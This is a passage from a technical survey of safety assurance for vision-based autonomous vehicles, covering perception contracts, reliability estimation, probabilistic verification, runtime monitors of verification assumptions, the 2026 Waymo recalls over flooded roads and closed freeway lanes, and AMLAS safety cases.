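- M(x) is the set of outputs that the contract permits in state x.
- g(y) is the controller's command when it receives the output y, and f(x, u) is the next state after the command u.
- I is a set of safe states.

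The contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every x in I and every e in a stated set of environments, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Preservation:** for every x in I and every y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in I.

If the car starts in I, conformance puts the first output inside the bound, and preservation then keeps the next state in I. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car never leaves I. In D, S ⊢ R, the bound M is S, the specification of the camera and network together, and proving preservation establishes the entailment.

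The limit on sensor error for the car in the cross-wind is a simple contract of this kind, and the induction for that car proves preservation. A contract can also be looser in some states than in others, as with TaxiNet.

A contract that permits every output is easy to conform to but will not keep the car safe, while one that permits only the exact truth would keep the car safe but is hard to conform to. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) also notes that the method can look circular, because conformance has to hold in the states that the system can reach, and finding those states requires knowing how large the perception errors are. The definition above avoids the circle by fixing I in advance. If both conditions hold on the whole of I, the induction shows that the car cannot leave I. The drawback is that the network must conform even in parts of I that the car never visits.

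Preservation does not involve images, so a person or a program can prove it. Conformance involves everything a camera might record, so researchers check it by sampling. According to Miao and colleagues, an earlier study of a lane-keeping system built M from data, verified preservation by analysing the control program, and tested conformance on recorded inputs and outputs. But if a thousand random samples contain no violation, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.3% for the distribution the samples came from.

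A vehicle cannot check M(x) while driving because x is unknown. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) reverse the mapping by learning from data a rule that takes the network's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that allowed for the whole set landed a quadcopter safely on a pad, while a baseline controller that did not use the set failed to do so.

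### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues apply a similar idea to a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Two existing networks, YOLO v8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings, provide the car's heading, its distance from the lane centre and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The correction works as follows:

1. A further network takes these estimates and returns a set of true states that could have produced them. It is a Bayesian neural network, meaning that its weights are random, so repeated runs give a spread of answers.
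2. The software discards any state outside I and selects the riskiest of the rest, the one closest to leaving the lane or hitting the vehicle ahead.
3. The controller acts as if the car were in that state.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays in I if the set always contains the true state. The proof also assumes that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This assumption is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a near vehicle is also enough for a distant one. It is less obvious for steering, because a sharp right turn that saves a car near the left edge of its lane could take a car near the right edge out of the lane. The measure of risk combines both kinds of distance, with weights chosen by trial.

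The Bayesian network was trained on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states from three hours of simulated driving. The experiments used the open-source simulator CARLA and covered 54 scenarios, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect, taken directly from the simulator | 54 |
| The two networks alone | 9 |
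| The two networks with the correction | 42 |

Without the correction, only the nine scenarios with clear skies were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and these took on average 2.8% longer to complete than with perfect perception. The researchers found from the logs of the remaining 12 that the true state had been outside the computed set, so the theorem did not apply. Nine of those 12 used the same controller, while another controller was safe in every scenario. The choice of controller affects which states the car reaches, and therefore where the networks have to conform.

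On data from scenarios not used in training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. A violation rate of 8.8% per step is far too high for a guarantee, because adding up the risk over successive steps, as in the inequality at the start of this section, gives a bound above 100% after 12 steps. The evidence that the correction helps therefore comes from the simulated drives, not the theorem. The 73% figure is also not the probability of safety on any given road, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme fog and rain for five of the six kinds of weather.

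### Weighting errors by how often each input occurs

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make the distribution part of the calculation. They divide all possible inputs to a classifier into small cells and write

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input comes from cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The values Opᵢ make up the operational profile, which describes how people will use the software.

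In a hypothetical example, a network misclassifies 0.1% of daytime images, 1% of dusk images and 10% of night images. If 70% of the images are taken in daytime, 25% at dusk and 5% at night, the overall misclassification rate λ is 0.82%. If a fleet using the same network takes 50% of its images in daytime, 20% at dusk and 30% at night, λ is 3.25%, about four times as high.

Dong and colleagues estimate λ in four steps:

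1. They choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on earlier findings that images with different labels are always some minimum distance apart.
2. They estimate each Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to the collected data.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network misclassifies. If the cell contains labelled data, that label is the correct answer. If the cell is empty, the correct answer is whatever label the network itself gives most often in that cell.
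4. They add up the weighted estimates and calculate an upper limit for λ with 97.5% confidence.

They demonstrate this on points in a square, including a set from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility, which they divide into 62,500 cells.

| Data | Error rate on test data | Estimated λ if all cells are equally likely | Estimated λ with the operational profile | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
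| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

For the Siemens data, the profile raises the estimate because the network's errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where many inputs fall.

More strangely, the error rate on test data is above the upper limit in every row, and almost ten times above it for the sparse data. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate is a direct estimate of λ, so the two should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to how robust these networks are. Another likely cause is the rule for empty cells. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote counts its wrong answer as correct, so the estimated error rate there is zero. That would explain why the difference is largest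 for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

The upper limits don't include this uncertainty. They also match the published formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the limit for the Siemens data would be about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

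The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method needs changes for images. Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers (eight for handwritten digits and 16 for small photographs), estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test a random sample of regions around the images. They also compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes images altered to mislead the network. For the photographs, adversarial training reduced the estimated λ even though ordinary test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%.

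In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Adversarial training improved its estimated reliability. In the other, a real wheeled robot recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered that robot's detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues concluded that such training can make a network less reliable overall.

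Dong and colleagues connect λ with the safety of the underwater vehicle using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. One path leads from a misclassified object through wrong path planning to the loss of a safe distance from the equipment. From a tolerable rate for that final event, engineers could work backwards to a target for λ. They suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but warn that data on it may be lacking. The definition of λ also assumes that successive inputs are independent, so a low λ does not determine how often ten errors occur in a row.

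### Carrying the uncertainty through to the whole system

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine measured perception errors with a proof about the closed loop. They assume that the controller and the vehicle's dynamics are known exactly and only the perception errors are not. Their method has three steps:

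1. **Abstraction.** They divide the true and estimated states into tiles. For each true tile, they record how often each estimate occurs and calculate a confidence interval for its probability. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each move is known only to lie within a range.
2. **Verification.** A program called a probabilistic model checker finds the lowest probability of satisfying R that any choice of values within those ranges allows. This lowest probability is 1 − β.
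3. **Validation.** They collect data in the environment where the system will operate, and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the same ranges.

The first two steps give a guarantee with one probability inside another:

P over the data [ P over runs (R holds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The outer probability accounts for the risk that the data were unrepresentative by chance, and the inner one accounts for the risk that a particular run violates R. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, for example, the claim is that we are 95% confident that at least 99% of runs satisfy R. For a new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α.

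In the first case study, a simulated agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model has 576 tiles, with 200 estimates collected in each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.6909 from the usual starting point and 0.8430 from a point much closer to the target. In simulation, the agent always succeeded. The guarantee is much lower because the tiles describe motion coarsely, and only about a fifth of the moves the model allows occur in the real system.

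Reducing the tile side from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998. The higher figure is outside the range of 0.6909 to 0.8430 that Peper and colleagues list elsewhere for the same tile size and α, and they do not explain the difference.

To test validation, the experiment added a constant error to the estimates. In four data sets without this error, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In all ten environments with errors of 2.45 or more, where the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, 1 − γ was zero. The experiment left out smaller errors because those environments could not be classified clearly, so it does not show how the method handles moderate changes.

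The reported 1 − γ is the median over all tiles, chosen because tiles with little data gave very low values. But the theorem applies only if the ranges are simultaneously correct in every tile that matters. If a run passes through ten tiles, each with an independent confidence of 0.78, the confidence that all ten are correct is only about 0.08. The median can show that an environment has changed, but it does not give the γ used in the theorem.

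The second case study is the "mountain car" problem, a common test in machine learning, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, while the controller receives the exact velocity. R is that the car reaches the top within 200 steps, and the guaranteed probability is 0.9991 from two starting states. Both starts are easy. In one, the car is at position 0.2 and already moving at its maximum speed of 0.07 per step towards the goal at 0.45, which is only about four steps away. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are hard to verify because the models quickly become too large or too conservative.

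Their method also draws the conditions that affect the camera independently at every step, so it cannot represent a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. If the detector missed 10 out of 200 frames in a tile, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would extend to about 9%. Even at that rate, the probability of ten misses in a row under independent draws is only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. More data would narrow the interval around 5% but would not correct this error. The model's state would have to include whatever persists between frames, such as the pedestrian's clothing or the density of the fog.

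### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Engineers could avoid these modelling problems by testing the whole system and counting failures. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if this chance is at most 5%, which requires about 3/p trials without a failure.

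| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the target failure probability per trial. If the target is one fatal accident per 100 million miles and each mile counts as a trial, testers need 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements so strict that failure-free testing alone would take too long to be feasible.

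The calculation assumes independent trials, so testing single frames may save less time than it seems to. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3 million in three and a half days. But if each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures come in clusters of ten on average, and clusters are a tenth as frequent as failures. Testers then need about 30/p frames instead of 3/p. A test with no failures provides no evidence of how failures cluster.

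Evidence from other sources can reduce the amount of testing needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with those beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing, perhaps because of the design process, that the failure rate is at most a tenth of p. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most p, they need about 0.83/p failure-free trials, or 83 million miles in the example above. If their prior confidence is only 50%, they need about 3.3/p, which is more than they would need without a prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could make testing feasible for an assessor who already has relatively high confidence. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019)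 cautions that for ultra-high reliability, the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. For a neural network, that evidence would have to come from something like a proof of preservation together with a large sample of conforming outputs.

The records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban junctions by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. It intervenes unnecessarily twice and fails to intervene when it should twice. At ten decisions a second, 50,000 decisions cover less than an hour and a half of driving and far fewer than 50,000 separate situations. Salako and Muhammad accept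 that treating such decisions as independent is approximate at best.

Their main finding is that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if the logs record only that the monitor failed and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor failed at all. If it makes the car brake and no accident follows, deciding whether the braking was needed depends on a simulation of what would have happened without it.

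A test record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Suppose a developer's cars drive 3 million miles a month and the developer retrains the network every month. Unless evidence from earlier versions carries over, the strongest claim that a month without failures can support is a rate of at most one failure per million miles, and a new version is already on the road by the time the developer can make that claim.

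## Stating, checking and monitoring assumptions about the environment

Testing a network, or proving something about it, can reduce only the second term of the bound P(R fails) ≤ P(D fails) + P(S fails). Suppose a car drives day and night, and its network violates its specification S once in 100 million hours, but for one hour a year the road is more slippery than the assumptions D allow. P(D fails) is then 1 in 8,760 per hour, so the bound stays above 1 in 10,000 per hour however good the network becomes. Evidence for D has to come from studying the road, the weather, the sensors and the people nearby.

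An assumption can be checked only if it is stated so that an observation could contradict it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys the assumptions behind published guarantees for software-controlled physical systems. It leaves out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no event would count as a violation. One of its better examples is that at most k of any m consecutive sensor readings are lost. If k is 2 and m is 10, anyone with a log of the readings can check this.

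### Five kinds of assumption

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws and quantities | On a wet road the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared | Measurements on a test track, with worn tyres and different surfaces |
| Behaviour of other people | The driver behind leaves enough room to stop | Recordings of traffic; for staff, training and supervision |
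| Sensor performance | A position reading is within 0.25 metres of the truth | Comparison with a more accurate instrument, in every kind of weather the argument covers |
| Fidelity of the model | The car moves as the equations predict, within a stated error | Replaying recorded commands through the model and comparing the predicted and actual motion |
| Likeness of operation to the data | Images on the road come from the same distribution as the test images | Statistical comparison of samples, repeated after deployment |

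When engineers use Newton's laws to model a car, the risk lies in the quantities they put into them, such as tyre grip, which changes with wear and temperature. The laws themselves don't need to be checked before the car goes on the road.

Assumptions about people are hard to keep true because, as Jackson warned, new machines change people's habits. If drivers learn that a robotaxi always gives way, they may start to cut in front of it, and recordings made before it arrived will no longer match the traffic around it.

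An inaccurate model of a car can still be useful if it allows every motion the real car can make. A proof about the model then also covers the car, even if the model allows some motions that the car can't make. Replaying recorded drives can reveal a motion that the model leaves out, but it can't show that the model includes every motion the car can make.

The last row of the table is specific to learned components. Distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the data and the distribution in operation, can take several forms. Familiar inputs can become more or less common, like the stop signs in Berry's example. New inputs can appear, such as a type of scooter that did not exist when people collected the images. The right answer can also change while the images stay the same, for instance if a city gives an existing road marking a new meaning, and comparing images will not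 detect this kind of change.

Even a test that can detect a shift may find no difference between two samples when their distributions differ in the rare cases that matter most for safety. If one road image in 10,000 is of a kind absent from the training data, a random sample of 10,000 road images has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues chose 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 43 are about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They searched with a fixed set of keywords, and excluded papers without a clear guarantee and papers too similar to ones they already had. They then coded the papers by hand using grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build their categories from the material:

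1. They marked every guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume".
2. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "human behaviour".
3. They grouped the tags into four categories, and coded a sample of 10–20% twice to check for consistency.

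This produced 423 assumptions, carrying 637 tags between them, and 321 guarantees.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | abstraction, validity of the model, properties and architecture of networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings, people, faults, tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | dynamics, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
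| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The tags "system abstraction" (35.5%) and "model validity" (14.3%) account for about half of the total. System abstraction covers properties of the chosen mathematical description, and model validity covers whether that description fits the real system. These two tags were also the most frequent among the assumptions behind safety guarantees, which were the most common type of guarantee. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers often leave the connection between reliable perception and safety unstated.

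The counts show that explicit assumptions about perception are rare, but they don't directly show that any are missing. Showing that would require knowing how many of the 104 papers have a proof that depends on a camera or a detector. Li and colleagues also warn that the abstraction tag may include some assumptions about perception, that their keywords favoured papers on modelling, and that authors may omit assumptions to meet page limits. They excluded research on human-machine interaction, which must partly explain why they found so few assumptions about human behaviour.

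Many of the safety guarantees also hold only if the system starts in one of a stated set of states. The car in the cross-wind, for example, starts at rest on the centre line. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe these starting states, state limits on sensor noise, delays and missed detections, and show how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. Doubling the sensor error of the cross-wind car was a small analysis of this last kind.

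### Combining several monitors into one confidence

Some assumptions usually hold but fail under certain conditions, so it helps to watch for those conditions while the system is running. Programs can already detect unusual inputs, but their output can be hard to relate to safety. For example, a detector can flag an unusual image of a stop sign, but it is unclear how far this undermines a proof that the car will not collide. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and proposes monitoring the assumptions of the proof itself.

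They had described the idea in an earlier position paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. It concerns an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the ocean floor and has to avoid obstacles without losing the pipeline. One network detects obstacles in images from a forward sonar, another finds the pipeline in images from a side sonar, and a third steers. A verification tool called Verisig showed that a model of the vehicle meets these requirements. The pipeline network was too complex to include in the model, so the researchers assumed that its errors stay within a bound. They list six assumptions:

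- A1: the vehicle's true state is among the starting states for which verification succeeded.
- A2: the vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded.
- A4: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are bounded.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacles that are not there.

Requiring all six at every moment would be needlessly strict. If the detector reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant because the detector has not missed it. If it reports nothing, A6 is irrelevant, and so is A3, because the controller is not using any distance to an obstacle. The guarantee therefore applies when

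(no obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A4, A5) or (obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A3, A4, A6)

This follows the position paper's explanation rather than its printed formula, which swaps A5 and A6, apparently by mistake. A monitor built from the printed formula would fail to account for a possible missed obstacle whenever the detector reported none, which is when a miss is dangerous.

Most of these assumptions refer to quantities that the vehicle can't observe, such as its true distance from an obstacle, so each monitor uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that its assumption holds. Suppose the detector reports no obstacle, and the monitors for A1, A2, A4 and A5 return 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all four hold is the product, about 0.82. If their relation is unknown, the probability can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.90. With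 four confidences of 0.7, the product is 0.24 and the range is 0 to 0.7, so the relation between the assumptions matters much more when confidence is low. In murky water, for example, one blurred sonar image can make the detector both miss one obstacle and misjudge the distance to another, so the position paper proposes monitoring assumptions about the same component together.

A monitor's output is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that among all the moments when it returns 0.9, the assumption holds in about 90%. Errors in the two directions have different consequences, since a false alarm interrupts the mission while a missed alarm may lose the vehicle. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define a conservative calibration error that measures only overconfidence:

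CCE = max over p of [p − P(A holds | the monitor returns p)]

If the assumption holds only 80% of the time when the monitor returns 0.9, the error is at least 0.1. If the error is never above zero, the monitor is conservative.

The 2021 paper compares five ways of combining the monitors. It bounds the calibration error of both the product and a weighted average, but bounds overconfidence only for the product. An average can be overconfident. In the example, the four confidences average about 0.95 with equal weights, but the probability that all four assumptions hold can't exceed the lowest confidence, 0.90. An average may still predict safety well, because a vehicle often stays safe when an assumption is false.

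Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on an underwater vehicle and on the mountain car, both with neural controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. Combination methods that learned from data on both the monitors and the assumptions did better still.

The combined confidence matches the chance of safety only if two further conditions hold: the model must account for most of the real vehicle's safe behaviour, and a violated assumption must usually lead to a failure. Otherwise the monitor will keep raising alarms while the vehicle is safe. For instance, if the proof covers only a noise-free sensor, the monitor will almost always report that the proof does not apply. A broader model avoids this but is harder to verify. Ruchkin and colleagues started with simple models and extended them as far as they could still verify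 them.

### Where monitoring stops helping

A monitor may itself be a learned component. The position paper describes a plan to monitor perception using a neural network's confidence in its own answers, calibrated on data. But calibration on one set of sonar images is reliable only for similar images. The monitor is supposed to detect unfamiliar conditions, so D must also include the assumption that conditions resemble those in the calibration data.

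A warning also has to come early enough. These monitors gather evidence over time, and if one needs two seconds of images before its confidence drops, a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres before the warning. The confidence also describes only whether the assumptions have held so far, while safety depends on the next few seconds. The position paper lists both predicting future confidence and responding to low confidence as open problems.

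As with the TaxiNet monitor, safety also depends on whether the system can reach a safe state after the warning. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in rising water may float away. The argument therefore also needs a requirement that the fallback is safe, which depends on further assumptions about brakes, space and other drivers.

### Flooded roads

In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had to recall 3,791 vehicles because of a defect in how they handled flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which US law required Waymo to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an incident on 20 April. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis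 after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), a creek in San Antonio swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later.

The requirement R is presumably that a car never enters water it can't cross. What failed depends on what S required:

- If S required the driving system to stop for water that might be impassable, the system violated S.
- If S required it only to slow down, the system met S. Then either D contained a false statement, such as that a slow car can cross any water on these roads, or D and S never entailed R.
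- If the component is only the perception software, and S required it to report such water, it met S. In that version of the argument, the software that plans the car's motion belongs to D, and the false assumption is that it stops the car after such a report.

The filing does not settle this, because it includes neither a specification nor a list of assumptions, and Waymo left the field for the cause empty. It does make it unlikely that the car simply failed to detect the water.

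Writing a better S is also difficult. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, says in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that cars generally have no equipment to measure a puddle's depth. "Stop if the water is deeper than 20 centimetres" is therefore not a specification under Jackson and Zave's first rule, because the depth is not a phenomenon shared by the car and the world. An S that the car can follow would also have to make it stop for some shallow water.

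As an interim remedy, Waymo strengthened D. From 20 April, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its maps to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. The new argument assumes that these controls will keep cars away from a road before it floods.

A month later, in Atlanta, they did not. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) reports that a weather station there measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours on 20 May. An empty Waymo got stuck in the water, and a second car, with a journalist on board, drove into flooded streets several times. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's internal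 triggers could take effect. A city street may not have counted as a higher-speed road under the recall. But by Waymo's own account the problem was timing, so an assumption in D was clearly false here.

Waymo's fallback was to stop offering rides, and it paused service in six southern cities (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Pausing service works only for cars that are not yet in trouble. On 18 November, several robotaxis in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams before Waymo paused service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company paused rides in the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing on a forecast gives more time than waiting for a flood,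 but it also cancels rides on days when the roads stay dry.

### Closed freeway lanes

A second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

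According to the filing, the system failed to recognise the signs in Phoenix. This violated S if S required the system to recognise every such sign. If S required only a minimum detection rate, the six misses do not show a violation, because the filing does not state how many signs the cars recognised. D may also have been false, because planned closures can be put on a map in advance, and an argument that relies on the map assumes it is complete.

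For the Bay Area, Waymo gives two explanations joined by "and/or": the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would again point to S. But if a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, its perception was adequate and the fault lay in the rule for choosing between two dangers. If the system's specification contained that rule, the car met S, and S was too weak to entail R. The field for the cause is empty here too. The remedy does not show which explanation is right, because it improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

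The events also show why failures across a fleet are not independent. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). At that rate, 13 events in a little over five weeks is about one per 200,000 trips, although presumably only a minority of trips use a freeway. Yet seven of the 13 happened in one region on one day. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake, so an average over trips can mislead just as an average over camera frames can.

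Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on documents from a further recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the latest incidents followed corrective actions for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, which again narrows the conditions of operation. The assumption that a driverless car will not be on a freeway is much easier to keep true than the one about floods, because the company chooses the routes and knows in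 advance where the freeways are.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had argued in June that restrictions of this kind are hard to make work because unexpected situations keep arising. He cited three problems (floods, construction zones and stopped school buses) for which Waymo made a quick fix, kept driving and then had further incidents. He chose these cases because the fixes failed, so they do not show how many other quick fixes succeeded. He also asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning made the problems harder to fix, but the two filings do not identify which parts of the system are learned.

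### Why "light rain" may not limit what a network sees

Restrictions like Waymo's change the operational design domain, which companies usually describe in terms such as "daylight", "urban roads" or "light rain". These terms suit permits and weather forecasts, but a network's inputs are pixels and laser returns, and the terms may not limit the input features that affect its output.

Suppose "light rain" means less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, a common limit in meteorology. This limits how much water falls, but not how many drops are on the camera lens, how strongly a low sun reflects off the wet road, or how much spray a lorry throws up. One drop on the lens that hides a distant pedestrian may affect the network's output more than doubling the rainfall would. The network might also work well in some heavy rain that the domain excludes.

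Flooding is even less closely tied to rainfall. In Atlanta, debris had clogged the storm drains. A road with a blocked drain can flood in a moderate shower, even if it stays passable in a downpour when the drain is clear. A limit on rainfall therefore does not limit the depth of water on the road.

Each condition can also be within its limits while the combination is new. A domain with ten conditions, such as the amount of rain, the height of the sun and the type of road surface, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations if each condition has three permitted levels. A data set may contain many images of rain, of dusk and of roadworks, but none of roadworks at dusk in the rain. The written description of the domain permits that combination, but an error rate measured on the data set is no evidence of the error rate in those conditions.

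Engineers could define the domain by quantities closer to the network's input, such as the contrast of the image or the distance at which a sensor still detects a reference object. One candidate is the measure Hu and colleagues used for frost, which is based on how much visual information survives. A car can check such a quantity while driving. But weather forecasts don't include image contrast, so a dispatcher planning for tomorrow would still need a rule that connects the forecast to the measurement, and that rule would be another assumption in D.

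## Writing the argument into a safety case and judging it

The evidence for a safety argument comes from people with different jobs. The engineers who test a network seldom also measure tyre grip or decide how hard a car should brake. A safety case collects the evidence in one place so that an assessor can follow the argument from R down to the individual test reports and look for gaps.

Many industries draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, or GSN. A rectangle contains a claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". A parallelogram below it contains the strategy for supporting the claim, such as taking each hazard in turn. Lines lead down to narrower claims and finally to circles, which refer to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications appear at the side, and a small diamond marks a part that still needs work. The notation records which claims are meant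 to support which, but it doesn't show whether that support is a proof or a guess.

### From a pedestrian crossing to a bounding box

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case around a learned component. The method's six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each ends with a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) pattern that developers fill in for their own system.

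AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, which other engineers supply after analysing its hazards. One of its examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Engineers allocate part of the task to the object detector, which must identify people on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. This allocated requirement mentions neither a network nor a measure of error. Developers then translate it into requirements on the model, such as these:

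- Each bounding box, the rectangle that the network draws around a pedestrian, is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
- The estimated position is within 5 pixels of the true one.
- The network detects whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- It does so in the full range of lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose.

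A detector that draws no boxes satisfies the requirement on box size, so the other requirements have to ensure that it finds people. An accuracy of 0.93 permits errors in 7% of cases. Someone therefore has to argue that a detector with these properties is good enough for the crossing.

In AMLAS, this argument supports claim G2.3, that the requirements on the model are a valid development of the allocated requirements. The requirements on the model are S and the descriptions of the system and its environment belong to D, so G2.3 means that S and D together entail the allocated requirements. Another claim, G2.2, is that the trained model satisfies S. Separating the two claims is useful because a test report supports G2.2 but not G2.3.

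Hawkins and colleagues name two common kinds of evidence for G2.3. Domain experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens. The simulation tests the entailment directly. But the same miss rate can be harmless if the misses are scattered and dangerous if they repeatedly affect the same pedestrians, so engineers should simulate the worst pattern of errors that S allows.

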